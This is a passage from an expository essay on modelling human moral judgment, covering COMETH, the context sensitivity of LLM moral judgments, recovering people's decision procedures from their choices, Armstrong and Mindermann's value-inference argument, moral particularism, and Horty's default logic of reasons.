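To predict judgments of a new scenario, COMETH has to assign the scenario to a context without knowing what people think of it. A language model lists five features typical of each context, such as an armed attacker, and marks which features each scenario has. COMETH learns a weight for each feature, uses the weights to score how well a scenario fits each context, and predicts the most common answer in the best-fitting context. For the farmer scenario, COMETH picks the right context, but with a probability of only about 38 percent, against 28 percent for the runner-up.

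#### Whether COMETH's comparison is fair

The paper reports that COMETH matched the majority's answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for language models prompted to judge each scenario directly. But COMETH, unlike the prompted models, had learned from these participants' judgments. The prompted models were also small or mid-sized open models, two with 7 or 8 billion parameters and one, Qwen, with 80 billion.

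Much of the gap for the small models comes from answers that weren't in the requested format. The paper's detailed results for the prompted models average about 44 percent, but they seem to count unusable answers as correct. With one prompt, for example, Llama 8B scores 100 percent on euthanasia without giving a single usable answer. Subtracting the unusable answers gives the reported 30 percent. Qwen always followed the format, so its scores can be compared without this problem. These are its average scores over the different prompts.

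| Action | Qwen alone | COMETH with Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Killing to protect | 54% | 91% |
| Stealing | 34% | 79% |
| Euthanasia | 15% | 67% |
| Illegal protest | 62% | 54% |
| Lying to support someone | 59% | 35% |
| Lying for self-interest | 44% | 31% |
| All six | 45% | 59% |

COMETH still does better overall, but by 14 percentage points, not by a factor of two. It does worse on illegal protest and both kinds of lying, and its scores for lying are about the same as random guessing among three answers.

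Even the 59 percent may be too high. The researchers held out two scenarios at a time when learning the weights, but they appear to have shown the language model all the scenarios, already grouped by people's judgments, when they had it list the features. Some features for stealing, such as "Toys from peers" and "Water from enemies", look like descriptions of single scenarios. A stricter test would exclude the held-out scenarios from every step.

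The fairest comparison would be with a language model that had also learned from the participants' judgments. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, trained such models on choices between gambles, a task without moral content. One version predicted the share of people choosing each gamble directly. Another wrote out reasons first and received a higher reward the closer its prediction was to the true share. Their average squared errors on new gambles were similar, at 0.0144 and 0.0148. The best earlier neural network, which received the probabilities and payoffs as numbers instead of text, had an error of 0.0113. Training a language model to write reasons therefore reduced accuracy only slightly in this task, but nothing guarantees that the prediction follows from the written reasons, as it would from a formula.

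### How context changes language models' judgments

COMETH's accuracy depends on whether it recognises which details matter to people. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* examines whether prompted language models respond to such details as people do. The researchers started with 302 dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule. They then wrote versions that spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced strangers with people close to the person deciding. For each change, they measured

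$$\text{shift} = P(\text{break the rule} \mid \text{new version}) - P(\text{break the rule} \mid \text{original}).$$

Most of the shifts in 22 language models were 5 to 15 percentage points towards breaking the rule. Models that usually followed the rules in the original dilemmas shifted about as much as the others. A developer therefore can't assume that a model with strict default answers will be unaffected by how a user describes a case.

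People shifted in the same direction as the language models, but for somewhat different reasons. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, close relationships had the largest effect, at 12 points, followed by vivid suffering at about 11 and explicit benefits at 8. For most of the models, explicit benefits had the largest effect.

Agreement with people on the original dilemmas was also a poor guide to whether a model would respond to changes as people do. GPT-4o-Mini agreed with people on 65 percent of the originals. The much weaker OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B agreed on 35 percent, yet its shifts in response to explicit benefits and vivid suffering correlated more closely with people's, at 0.52 and 0.61 compared with 0.40 and 0.50. Each correlation is based on at most 20 dilemmas, so these differences could easily be due to chance. Still, the result is a reason to test models on changes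 to a case as well as on fixed cases, as Jiang and colleagues did with Delphi.

The researchers could also make a model more or less sensitive to context by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity as it answered, a technique called *activation steering*. Lower sensitivity might suit a legal assistant that should stick closely to rules. But steering is much less precise than editing a program, where one can let a child's illness justify an exception without changing how anything else counts.

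### Comparing the approaches

The accuracies in this table come from different tasks, so they can't show which approach is most accurate overall.

| Approach | Accuracy | Human judgments needed | New kinds of case | Reads free text | How to correct it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on text (Delphi) | 93% on everyday situations | 1.7 million | Good on everyday cases, unreliable on strange ones | Yes | Add examples and retrain |
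| Prompted language model | 84% on rule-breaking (GPT-4), 45% on COMETH's scenarios (Qwen) | None | Accepts any case, but may weigh context differently from people | Yes | Change the prompt or steer its activity |
| Small network on coded facts (Goel and colleagues) | 77% on the Moral Machine | Millions | Only cases built from the same characters | No | Retrain, or try to alter the part responsible |
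| Formula improved with a network (Agrawal and colleagues) | 77% on the Moral Machine | About 15 million | Only cases with the same features | No | Change a weight or add a term |
| Language model with a formula (Kwon and colleagues) | 84% on rule-breaking | Judgments of 148 scenarios | Needs suitable features or a theory | Yes | Correct a feature's value or the formula |
| COMETH | About 60% on its own scenarios | About 17 for each of 300 scenarios | Only actions it has learned | Yes | Correct a feature or its weight |

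In comparisons on the same cases, readable models have often matched end-to-end models on verdicts. Agrawal and colleagues' formula tied with their network, and Kwon and colleagues' hybrids tied with GPT-4. End-to-end models have a clearer advantage in the range of cases they can handle. For example, Delphi accepts almost any short description of an action, while the formula for Hank covers only payments for damaging property.

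Some approaches need less data than the table suggests. Delphi reached 86.9 percent accuracy with a thousandth of its training examples, because the language model it started from already encoded a great deal of knowledge. The kind of examples matters too. When Jiang and colleagues included more specific situations, such as "speaking loudly in a library" as well as "speaking", accuracy was higher even with one-seventh as many examples. The formula for Hank needs little data because theory settles everything in it except two numbers.

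A formula may work as well as before when only the values of its features change, just as ROTE's programs outperformed a network trained to imitate agents when the agents moved to a new grid. But the formula will fail when a new consideration appears. In some of the scenarios about Hank, the stranger threatens his son. The formula has no variable for a threat, but GPT-4 included it when the researchers let it choose the features. A practical hybrid might therefore use a formula from psychology where one exists and ask a language model to look for facts that the formula leaves out.

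Readable models are easiest to correct when the mistake is in the judgment. If a program treated $15 million as a reasonable amount to spend on Christmas presents, someone could lower a threshold and rerun it. Delphi's developers would have to collect more examples and retrain the network, which might not fix the error. The language model in a hybrid can also misread the facts, but the misreading is visible. COMETH's record of the farmer's case includes an armed attacker, although the scenario as printed mentions only a stranger walking towards the barn. A reader can spot the discrepancy and remove the feature. If a prompted language model made the same assumption and returned only "support", the output wouldn't show the mistake.

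## Whether the recovered program is the one the person used

Someone can read, run and correct a program that models a person's choices without knowing whether the person ever followed it. A hospital that wants to know how Omar would rank next month's patients only needs a program that gets his choices right, but a psychologist who wants to know how Omar decides needs one that also reasons as he does. So does Omar, if he would trust no other kind. Keswani and colleagues distinguish a match in decisions from a match in decision processes, and point out that earlier assessments of moral preference models mostly dealt with decisions.

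A researcher might claim only that the five-clause program inferred from Omar's ten choices predicts his choices between patients like those he has already judged. Accuracy on held-out choices is the right evidence for this claim, and a weighted sum or a neural network could also predict those choices well.

She might also claim that the program would predict his choices in new kinds of cases, such as patients with five dependents or a scarce drug instead of a kidney. Testing it on pairs held back from the original set can't support this claim, because those pairs resemble the ones she used to fit the program. She would need to fit it on one kind of case and test it on another.

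Her strongest claim would be that Omar goes through the program's checks in order and stops at the first one that decides the choice. Choices can refute this claim but can't establish it. For example, if every patient has fewer than ten dependents and has waited less than ten years, Ruth's priority order and the weighted sum that reproduces it give the same answer for every pair of patients.

### Choosing cases that separate two programs

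Suppose nobody in Omar's ten pairs had more than one dependent. The second clause of his program checks whether a patient has any dependents. If the researcher replaces it with a clause that counts them, the new program makes the same ten choices and still has five clauses, so both programs have the same likelihood and length prior. If she adds the new program to her list, each gets a posterior of about 48 percent, and more pairs of the same kind would leave them tied.

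To tell the two programs apart, she needs to compare a patient who has one dependent with a patient who has more, such as three, and give the first patient an advantage in years gained. The original program then ties on its second clause and stops at years gained, where it selects the patient with one dependent. If the patients were otherwise alike, it would also tie on years gained and reach a later clause that selects the patient with more dependents, so both programs would select the same patient.

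The table shows three such pairs. In each pair, both patients have waited three years. The last column adds an alternative program that, like the original, counts dependents once no matter how many there are, but ignores differences of up to five years of life.

| First patient | Second patient | Any dependents count once | Each dependent counts | Count once, ignore small gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
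| 1 dependent, 14 years gained | 3 dependents, 14 years gained | Second | Second | Second |
| 1 dependent, 14 years gained | 3 dependents, 12 years gained | First | Second | Second |
| 1 dependent, 20 years gained | 3 dependents, 12 years gained | First | Second | First |

If Omar chooses the second patient in the middle pair, he may be counting dependents or ignoring a gap of two years. His choice in the last pair distinguishes these explanations. Omar may make a mistake on any one pair, so the researcher should use several pairs of each kind.

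With many candidates, a computer can run all of them on every possible pair and pick the most informative one. Let $w_i$ be program $i$'s posterior and $p_i$ the probability it gives to Omar choosing the first patient. The expected information from his answer, in bits, is

$$H\!\left(\sum_i w_i p_i\right) - \sum_i w_i H(p_i), \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

The expected information gain is 0.53 bits when two equally probable programs predict opposite choices with 90 percent confidence. It is zero when both programs give each option a 50 percent chance. If every candidate program does this for a pair of options, Omar's answer is as hard to predict as it could be, but it doesn't help the researcher work out which program is right.

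Existing studies contain some suitable pairs. Dickerson and colleagues used 14 pairs from an earlier study in which patients had zero, one or two dependents. Nine pairs varied a single attribute, and in the other five, attributes conflicted. The single-attribute pairs show whether an attribute counts for or against a patient, but they can miss differences that appear only when attributes conflict, as in the first row of the table. In other scenarios, they added a third option, such as flipping a coin. This would let people who care whether a patient has dependents, but not how many, say that two patients are tied, although someone who feels torn might pick it too.

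### Not caring or not believing

A program can predict every choice a person makes without showing what the person values. Suppose waiting time never affects Ines's choices. She may not care how long patients have waited, or she may care but think the hospital's records of waiting times are worthless.

Let $w$ be how much a year of actual waiting matters to her, and $r$ how many more years she expects a patient to have actually waited for each extra year on the record. An extra recorded year then adds $w \times r$ to a patient's score. Her choices reveal only this product. A program that leaves out waiting time therefore fits her choices perfectly if she doesn't care about waiting ($w = 0$), but also if she doesn't expect patients with longer recorded waits to have actually waited longer ($r = 0$).

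The explanations predict different choices if she learns that independent auditors have found the records accurate. If she cared about waiting time all along, $r$ rises from 0 to about 1 and she starts to favour patients who have waited longer, but if she never cared, her choices stay the same. If distrust had been the reason, a hospital that had adopted her program before the audit would go on ignoring waiting time, against her values.

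The test isn't perfect, because news of an audit might suggest to Ines that waiting time ought to matter. The researcher could check for this by telling her about an audit of another fact she ignores, such as patients' working hours. If she then starts to count working hours as well, she may be responding to what the researcher seems to find important.

People with opposite values can even make the same choice if their beliefs also differ. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) gives an example in which Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet instead of folding. She may want his money and think, based on the odds, that her hand is better. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and his confidence has convinced her that his hand is better. Watching what she does when she knows his cards would normally show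 which of these she wants.

### Why a preference for simplicity is not enough

One might hope that enough observations, together with a preference for simple explanations, would always separate values from mistaken beliefs and poor reasoning. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that they can't. They describe a person by a *reward function* $R$, which scores every action in every situation by how well it serves the person's values, and a *planner* $p$, which turns values into choices. The planner includes all the person's biases and limitations. Together they produce the policy $\pi$:

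$$p(R) = \pi.$$

The observer is assumed to know $\pi$ completely, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, so more observations can't help. The task is to infer $p$ and $R$ from $\pi$.

Without further assumptions, the observer can't rule out any values at all. For any $R$, there is a planner that ignores $R$ and produces $\pi$ anyway. This is unsurprising, since a theory that allows any kind of reasoning can explain any behaviour. The usual remedy is to prefer simple explanations, as the length prior did for Omar's programs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out both $p$ and $R$, and show that some absurd explanations are also very short:

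- The person values nothing and follows $\pi$ regardless.
- The person values doing exactly what $\pi$ prescribes, and does it perfectly.
- The person values doing anything except what $\pi$ prescribes, and always takes the worst action by that standard.

The proof is brief. Take any explanation $(p, R)$ that fits the behaviour, including the sensible one. A short instruction, "apply $p$ to $R$", turns it into $\pi$. A few more instructions turn $\pi$ into any of the absurd explanations. If $K$ is the length of the shortest program and $c$ is the length of these extra instructions, then

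$$K(\text{absurd explanation}) \leq K(p, R) + c.$$

So no explanation, however sensible, can be shorter than an absurd one by more than $c$.

A second result is that reversing both the values and the planner leaves the choices unchanged. If $-R$ reverses every score and $-p$ is the planner that treats any values as their opposite, then $(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$. For example, Ruth's choices fit someone who wants to give kidneys to the patients who would gain the most life, and who picks the best option. They also fit someone who wants to give kidneys to the patients who would gain the least, but who reliably picks the option she considers worst. The two descriptions are about equally long.

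The proofs assume a "reasonable" programming language, in which the extra instructions are short. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is a single symbol, but they would need to know that explanation already to choose the language. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider measures of simplicity that count running time. Under those measures, the result still holds for the explanation in which the person values nothing, and for the other two if the planner can read the code that computes the values.

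#### Replies to the argument

The inequality doesn't show that the absurd explanations are simpler than the sensible one. If the sensible explanation were the shortest way to generate the person's behaviour, the absurd ones would need extra instructions on top of it. With $c$ at 10 bits, those instructions could make an absurd explanation about a thousand times less probable under a length prior.

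Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible explanation is much longer than the shortest one. They argue that it has to specify the size of every human bias, that people disagree about what counts as a bias, and that nobody has found a simple method of inferring values from behaviour. These arguments are suggestive at best. Human behaviour is also very complex, so a long explanation of it might still be the shortest available. This reply doesn't help much with reversed values, though, since the description of a reversed Ruth needn't be any longer.

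Another reply is that the argument proves too much, because it would also apply to physics. One could explain the history of the universe by simple laws and a starting state, or by a "law" that just lists everything that happens, yet physicists use simplicity to choose between theories. However, physicists can predict events without correctly separating laws from starting state, and a model can likewise predict Ruth's choices without correctly separating her values from her reasoning. The theorem is therefore no obstacle to claims about prediction, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to keep a person's values and correct her mistakes, as a hospital might after the audit.

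People do seem to recognise each other's values and mistakes fairly well. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people share *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about which values are likely and what counts as reasonable thinking that they couldn't have learned from observation alone. The test with Ines depends on such an assumption. If she starts to favour longer waits after the audit, an observer could say that she values waiting time only when auditors have checked the records. Most people would reject this as a bizarre thing to value, and a researcher who states the assumption can reasonably do the same.

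### How often people change their answers

Any test based on choices also has to allow for people answering the same question differently at different times, as Boerstler and colleagues found. In their second study, which repeated six pairs twice in each session, people gave their usual answer 86 to 88 percent of the time on the three controversial pairs and about 99 percent of the time on the three easy ones. Only five of the 52 participants answered all six pairs the same way every time. Misclicks probably don't explain most of the changes, because participants had to confirm each choice and went back to alter it less than 2 percent of the time.

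If half the pairs in a test were as hard as the controversial ones and half were easy, a model that always predicted a person's usual answer would be right about 93 percent of the time. The best individual models in Boerstler and colleagues' two studies averaged 91 and 89 percent. When models are this close to that limit, a better account of how someone decides can raise accuracy by only a few percentage points, which is one reason very different models often tie.

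The true limit is probably somewhat lower, because this measure makes people look more consistent than they are. Someone who answered the same pair 20 times by tossing a coin would, on average, give their more common answer about 59 percent of the time. But a model could exceed the limit by predicting when people depart from their usual answer, for instance because they are tired.

Boerstler and colleagues point out that difficult pairs reveal the most about where a person draws the line, but people's answers to them are the least stable. An answer to a pair on which two equally probable programs disagree provides about 0.92 bits of information if the person slips 1 percent of the time, and 0.42 bits if they slip 14 percent of the time. Researchers can compensate by repeating the pair on different days or making the contrast larger. For example, comparing one dependent with six should be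 easier than a closer comparison for someone who counts dependents, and no different for someone who doesn't.

#### Changes that are not random

When people answer the same question differently, some may have changed their procedure rather than made a random slip. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) studied 404 people who judged pairs of kidney patients in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. On average, people changed their answers to repeated pairs 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the pair. Models fitted to a person's separate sessions also agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart, which suggests gradual change in addition to random error.

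The researchers divided participants by how stable their answers and their fitted models were. Neural networks trained on each person's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people who were less stable on both measures than for the 147 who were more stable on both. The gap was 5 points for a language model trained on everyone's choices together, but that model was less accurate than the individual networks for every group. For the least stable people, individual models fitted to one session generally got worse as time passed.

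People whose answers were stable tended to rely on fewer features in later sessions. They might have become tired and put in less effort, or they might have worked out what mattered to them. A model should probably follow the change only in the second case. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which happened from choices alone and need to collect people's reasons too.

### Looking for evidence of the steps

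Before collecting data, researchers can run a *recovery test* on the planned pairs, like the one in which the two-stage model recovered DM1's thresholds. For Omar, a researcher would simulate one decider who counts dependents and another who doesn't. If the method couldn't distinguish them, she would need different pairs.

In their second study, Boerstler and colleagues fitted separate models to different sessions from the same person, and the models made the same prediction for about 80 percent of all possible pairs. For a simulated decider who followed a strict priority order without errors, the figure was only 89 percent. Around half of the disagreement for real people could therefore have come from fitting models to 60 choices at a time, rather than from people changing their procedure between sessions.

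Recovery tests show what a method would find if people used the procedures that researchers thought to simulate, but they can't show that people actually use those procedures. Researchers should therefore also simulate deciders whose procedures the method can't express, to see what misleading program it returns.

Response times can distinguish procedures that lead to the same choices. Someone who adds, like Maya, should slow down when the totals are close. Someone who follows Ruth's order should decide as quickly when one patient would gain one more year than the other as when the difference is ten years, but take longer when the patients tie on years and she has to look at dependents. In Boerstler and colleagues' second study, the median time on each controversial pair was 8 seconds when people departed from their usual answer and 6 seconds when they gave it. This suggests that people were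 hesitating over close cases rather than being careless, but it doesn't prove that they were adding, because someone with a priority order might also hesitate if she was unsure which feature should come first.

A display that hides each fact until the participant clicks on it gives more direct evidence. If Ruth opens the years gained, finds a difference and chooses without opening anything else, she can't have added up all the features. But she may open everything and still ignore most of it. Having to click may also encourage people to use simpler procedures than they normally would.

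Researchers can also ask people to think aloud. LeGris and colleagues often found several programs for the same wrong answer, and they suggest this method for learning how people infer the rules they apply. But in the kidney interviews by Keswani and colleagues, four of the 20 participants changed their opinions during the discussion, and six expressed uncertainty about their decisions. Asking people to explain themselves may therefore change how they decide. People may also describe a procedure they approve of instead of the one they use. A researcher can test a description by turning it into a program and using it to predict new choices before fitting anything to the person's earlier choices.

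The most direct way to deal with cases like Ines's is to ask about beliefs. The researcher could ask how much she trusts the waiting-time records and what she would choose if they were known to be correct. Her answers are also behaviour, so using them means assuming that she understands her own beliefs and reports them honestly. That assumption is easier to accept if her answers predict her later choices. If Ines says she distrusts the records, and then favours patients with longer waits after the audit but still ignores their working hours, her choices support her explanation when they could have contradicted it.

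## Whether moral judgment can be written down as a procedure

The tests on Omar's choices could show that he doesn't use a particular program, but they assume that he could be using some program. Philosophers called *moral particularists* doubt this, because they think good moral judgment doesn't consist in applying general principles to cases. Jonathan Dancy, the best known of them, explains the view in *Moral Particularism*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. His opponents, *generalists*, hold that moral thought depends on principles.

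The particularist case against moral procedures has three steps:

1. A fact that counts in favour of an act in one case can count against it in another, or not count at all.
2. If facts behave this way, no finite set of principles settles every case.
3. Being good at moral judgment is therefore not a matter of having such a set and applying it.

Dancy's own conclusion is a little weaker than the second step. He holds that there may be some true moral principles, but that good moral thinking doesn't depend on having enough of them. He thinks this is perhaps the strongest defensible version.

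### Facts that change sides

Dancy calls the first step the *holism of reasons*, and he thinks it holds for reasons of every kind. If an object looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the red appearance is a reason to believe the object is blue. It is no longer any reason to believe the object is red, not even a weak one outweighed by stronger evidence.

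His moral and practical examples work the same way. Illegality usually counts against an act, but it can count in the act's favour if the aim is to protest against a law that interferes in private life. Having promised to do something is usually a reason to do it, but perhaps not if you had earlier promised not to keep your next three promises. Wiping the sweat from someone's brow is considerate, but nobody has a reason to do it for a torturer.

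Priya's choices showed that one fact can change how much another matters. Holism goes further, because it allows a fact to count in favor of an act in one case and against it in another. Maya's weighted sum can't represent this, since a positive weight stays positive whatever the other facts are. Cousins and colleagues likewise assumed that each feature counts consistently for or against a patient. That assumption is probably safe for years of life gained, but it would be a poor one for whether an act is legal.

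In 1930, the philosopher W. D. Ross held that some facts always count in favor of an act or always count against it. He listed several *prima facie duties*, including keeping promises, being just, showing gratitude and not causing harm. On his view, breaking a promise always counts against an act, but another duty can outweigh it. Dancy gives the example of an unjust act that would save Holland from flooding. The act might be right overall, but its injustice would still count against it. Even Ross doesn't offer a complete procedure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), he saw no use in looking for exceptionless principles about what to do when duties conflict.

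A follower of Ross can say that the torturer's discomfort counts in favour of wiping his brow, but is far outweighed by what he is doing. Both sides agree that nobody should wipe it, so this example can't decide between them. A case in which the other reasons are evenly balanced might. Suppose someone threatened you until you promised him your spare concert ticket. The threat is over, you bear him no grudge, and you could give the ticket to him or to a neighbour who would enjoy it just as much. If the promise still has some weight, he should get the ticket, but if the threat cancelled it, you have no reason to prefer him. Many people would probably say that the threat cancelled the promise, which favours Dancy.

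Ross's defenders can answer that only some duties are basic. Dancy gives the example of a duty to go to London to see his son Hugh. Hugh's expectation that he will come is a reason to go on some days but not on others, because it matters only when it connects to a basic duty, such as keeping a promise. Others hold that the virtues are what stays constant, so generosity or honesty always counts in an act's favour. Dancy replies that wiping a torturer's brow is considerate, but that this does not make the act any better.

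Dancy also asks how anyone could learn from one case that a fact counts the same way everywhere. The usual answer is that a fact matters in this case if it would settle the issue in any case where it was the only relevant fact. Dancy objects that this is true of every fact, and compares the test to measuring a footballer's contribution by imagining the match with no other players on the field. Researchers who vary one attribute of a patient at a time, as Dickerson and colleagues did, can make the more modest claim that the attribute counts a certain way when the other facts are as described.

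### Whether the conditions ever run out

Holism alone doesn't rule out a program, because a program can make a fact's direction depend on other facts. Dancy's drug example takes three lines:

```
if the object looks red:
    if you have taken the drug: believe it is blue
    otherwise: believe it is red
```

Sean McKeever, Michael Ridge and Pekka Väyrynen have all made this reply to the second step. McKeever and Ridge add that Kant, who was not a particularist, arguably accepted a form of holism. For him, the fact that an act would make someone happy counts in its favour if the act is consistent with the moral law, and otherwise counts for nothing. Dancy has answered that if reasons vary with context, any principles that fit them would be "cosmic accidents". But this depends on what morality is. If being good were the same thing as being a pleasure without malice, for example, it would not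 be an accident that the principle "pleasures without malice are good" was true.

Whether the list of conditions ever ends is still disputed. Suppose we start with the principle that having promised to do something is a reason to do it. Someone objects that the promised act may be immoral, so we add "and the act is not immoral". Someone else mentions promises made under duress, so we add another condition. Dancy sees "no obvious stopping point", although he allows that people may eventually run out of counterexamples.

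He also objects that the long version of the principle includes conditions that are not reasons. That you promised is a reason to act, but the absence of duress only *enables* the promise to be a reason. In his view, the finished list would therefore guarantee that it contained a reason, and he sees no need for such a guarantee. A program can still represent this distinction. In Priya's first clause, `if both years_gained >= 5: prefer dependents`, the condition about years favours neither patient but allows dependents to count.

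In one sense a complete list must exist. Most philosophers on both sides agree that two cases can't differ morally unless they also differ in some other way, so an enormous table could in principle pair every possible description of a case with the right verdict. Like the lookup table that matched all ten of Omar's choices, this table would be full of irrelevant detail and explain nothing, so neither side counts it as a set of principles. Particularism is therefore compatible with a neural network that predicts moral judgments very well, but it gives reason to doubt that any procedure can be both short enough to read and right in every case.

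Generalists such as McKeever and Ridge argue that the list is finite. Wise people judge well in a wide range of new situations, and McKeever and Ridge think this would be impossible unless a limited number of considerations, enablers and defeaters worked in regular ways. Critics reply that people gain knowledge in other areas without principles, and that even wise people may fail in completely unfamiliar circumstances. If wise people do fail in some cases, a finite program could in principle match their judgment without being complete.

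Selim Berker considers a function that takes all the reasons in a case, each marked as for or against an act, and returns a verdict. He argues that particularists have to deny that anyone could write this function down in finite form, because accepting this would commit them to many exceptionless principles. But if they deny it, it is hard to see what they mean when they say that a fact "counts in favour" of an act, since counting in favour would then have no stateable connection with what one should do.

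### Judging without a rulebook

John McDowell makes the related claim that nobody can codify virtue. A kind person reliably does the kind thing because she sees that the situation calls for it, not out of blind habit. In a 1979 paper quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on generalism, McDowell writes that one knows what to do "by being a certain kind of person", who sees situations in a distinctive way, rather than by applying universal principles.

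A moral judgment may follow principles even when the person sees the answer immediately. Fluent speakers can tell at once that a sentence is ungrammatical, though grammar may follow rules they couldn't state. In Marr's terms, McDowell's description is evidence about the steps a person goes through. A researcher could accept that description while offering a program only as a summary of the person's judgments.

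McDowell also draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's discussion of what it takes to follow a rule. Someone who continues a series by adding two each time has to understand what counts as doing the same thing again. Another rule couldn't supply this understanding, because she would have to understand how to apply that rule too. However, if moral competence is more than a set of rules for this reason, so is competence with any concept, including addition. We can still write down a procedure for adding and build cash registers that follow it.

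The argument is stronger when it concerns whether a rule's terms apply to the facts of a case. A program can contain the condition "not under duress", but somebody has to decide whether a father's threat to sell the family house amounts to duress. The programs in earlier sections take that decision as an input, so even when a program is readable, the person who coded its inputs may have made much of the moral judgment.

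Particularists deny that moral knowledge is knowledge of principles, so they need another account of how people learn from experience. Dancy compares moral knowledge to knowing the word "and". Competent speakers use it in "two and two make four" and in "And what do you think you're doing?" without deriving either use from a core meaning. Similarly, past cases teach a person what sort of difference cruelty or a promise can make. From them she learns that either might well matter in a new case, without concluding that it must.

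### Reasons as default rules

Some philosophers accept that the conditions are open-ended and try to state principles that allow for this. Richard Holton suggests the form "if an act is a lie, and that's it, then it is wrong", where "that's it" means that no other principle overrides this one in that case. Mark Lance and Margaret Little say that lying is wrong under normal conditions, which don't hold when a murderer asks where his victim is hiding or when players bluff in a game. These principles are short, but a program would still need a way to check that nothing else is relevant.

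According to a review of the philosopher John Horty's book *Reasons as Defaults* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the computer scientist Raymond Reiter developed *default logic* by adding *default rules* to ordinary logic. A default rule lets one draw a conclusion unless something blocks it, without having to list in advance everything that might. Horty treats a reason as the premise of a default rule that applies to the case, and he gives some rules priority over others.

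Nair and Horty (2014), in *The Logic of Reasons*, give the example of a restaurant whose new chef and excellent reviews are both reasons to eat there. Reasons can also conflict. In an invented case, you have promised to meet Emma, Max is drowning, and you can't do both. The two rules are

$$\delta_1: \text{promised} \rightarrow \text{meet Emma}, \qquad \delta_2: \text{Max is drowning} \rightarrow \text{rescue Max}.$$

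To find out what follows, we look for a stable set of rules. A rule belongs in the set if it passes three tests:

- Its premise is true, given the facts and the conclusions of the other rules in the set.
- Its conclusion is consistent with the facts and with the conclusions in the set.
- No rule with higher priority has a true premise and a conclusion that conflicts with it.

A set is *stable* if it contains every rule that passes and no others. Without priorities, there are two stable sets, one containing only $\delta_1$ and the other only $\delta_2$. If we accept $\delta_1$, you will meet Emma, so $\delta_2$ fails the test of consistency. If we accept $\delta_2$, then $\delta_1$ fails it. If $\delta_2$ has the higher priority, the set containing only $\delta_1$ is no longer stable, because $\delta_1$ fails the last test. The only remaining answer is to rescue Max.

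The promise is still a reason here, as Ross would insist, since its rule applies and merely loses. Horty represents Dancy's cases differently, with rules about other rules. If Emma extracted the promise by threats, a third rule can say

$$\delta_3: \text{promised under threat} \rightarrow \text{disregard } \delta_1.$$

The promise then gives you no reason to meet Emma even if Max is safe at home. The drug example uses a rule of the same form, plus another that lets you infer from an object's red appearance that it is blue. The logic can therefore use a finite list of general rules to distinguish a reason that is outweighed from one that no longer counts as a reason.

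### Letting past cases set the priorities

A particularist will doubt that anyone can fix the priorities in advance. In later work, Horty takes them from past decisions, as common-law judges follow precedent. On his *reason model*, a decision shows that the reason it rests on outranks all the reasons on the losing side of that case. Later decisions must be consistent with the rankings so far.

Suppose the drowning is the first case, and in the second, Emma will die without the insulin you promised to bring her.

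| Case | For meeting Emma | For rescuing Max | Decision | Ranking it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Promise | Drowning | Rescue Max, because he is drowning | {promise} < {drowning} |
| 2 | Promise, insulin | Drowning | Meet Emma, because of the promise and the insulin | {drowning} < {promise, insulin} |

The two decisions are consistent, even though they go in opposite directions. The drowning outweighs the promise alone in the first case, but the promise and the insulin together outweigh the drowning in the second. Justifying the second decision by the promise alone would contradict the first, because it would rank the promise above the drowning.

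One can also describe the second decision as adding an exception. The rule "if Max is drowning, rescue him" becomes "if Max is drowning, rescue him, unless you promised to bring Emma insulin that she needs to live". The legal philosophers Joseph Raz and A. W. B. Simpson held that a later court may change an earlier rule only by narrowing it, and only if the narrower rule still gives the original result in the cases that relied on the earlier one. The new rule meets both conditions. Horty proves that following precedent in this way is equivalent to keeping the rankings consistent.

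Past cases still constrain new ones. If Max and his sister are both drowning, and only an ordinary promise favours meeting Emma, you have to rescue them. Putting the promise first would mean ranking it above every reason for the rescue, including Max's drowning on its own, and the first case rules that out.

This is a good answer to the worry about endless conditions, because the list is finite at every stage and there is a definite test for adding to it. But it isn't a complete procedure for judging, because when a new fact appears on Emma's side, the first case may leave both decisions open, and someone has to choose. A particularist could accept the whole model and say that moral competence consists of making that choice well. The reason model in its basic form also assigns each fact permanently to one side, as Ross did, so it needs something like the rules about rules to handle facts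 that favor different sides in different cases.

Researchers who wanted to model people this way would need to know people's reasons as well as their choices. If Omar chose to bring the insulin and gave no reason, a researcher couldn't tell whether Omar had made an exception to his earlier decision or changed his mind about promises.

#### Ranking values instead of reasons

Researchers in artificial intelligence and law have similarly used past cases to rank values. Carole Hafner and Donald Berman studied an English case from 1844, in which a fisherman was closing a large net around some fish when a rival entered through the remaining gap and caught them. Letting people earn a living by productive work was a value that supported the fisherman's case, while economic competition supported the rival's. The court could promote one value only at the expense of the other, and it found for the rival.

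Trevor Bench-Capon turned this idea into a formal model called a *value-based argumentation framework*. It consists of arguments, a record of which arguments attack which, a value that each argument promotes, and an audience's ranking of the values. Argument $A$ defeats argument $B$ for an audience if $A$ attacks $B$ and the audience doesn't rank $B$'s value above $A$'s. The fisherman's argument and the rival's argument attack each other. If the audience ranks livelihood above competition, the fisherman's argument defeats the rival's and isn't defeated by it. The opposite ranking reverses this result. If the audience ranks neither value above the other, each argument defeats the other and the dispute is unresolved.

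The 1844 decision fits an audience that puts competition first, so a later court could use it as evidence of that ranking. But the evidence is indirect, because the judges may have cared more about livelihood and thought that nobody owns a fish until the net is closed. The same problem arose with Ines, who could have made her choices either because she disregarded waiting time or because she distrusted the records.

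### An agent that learns reasons from feedback

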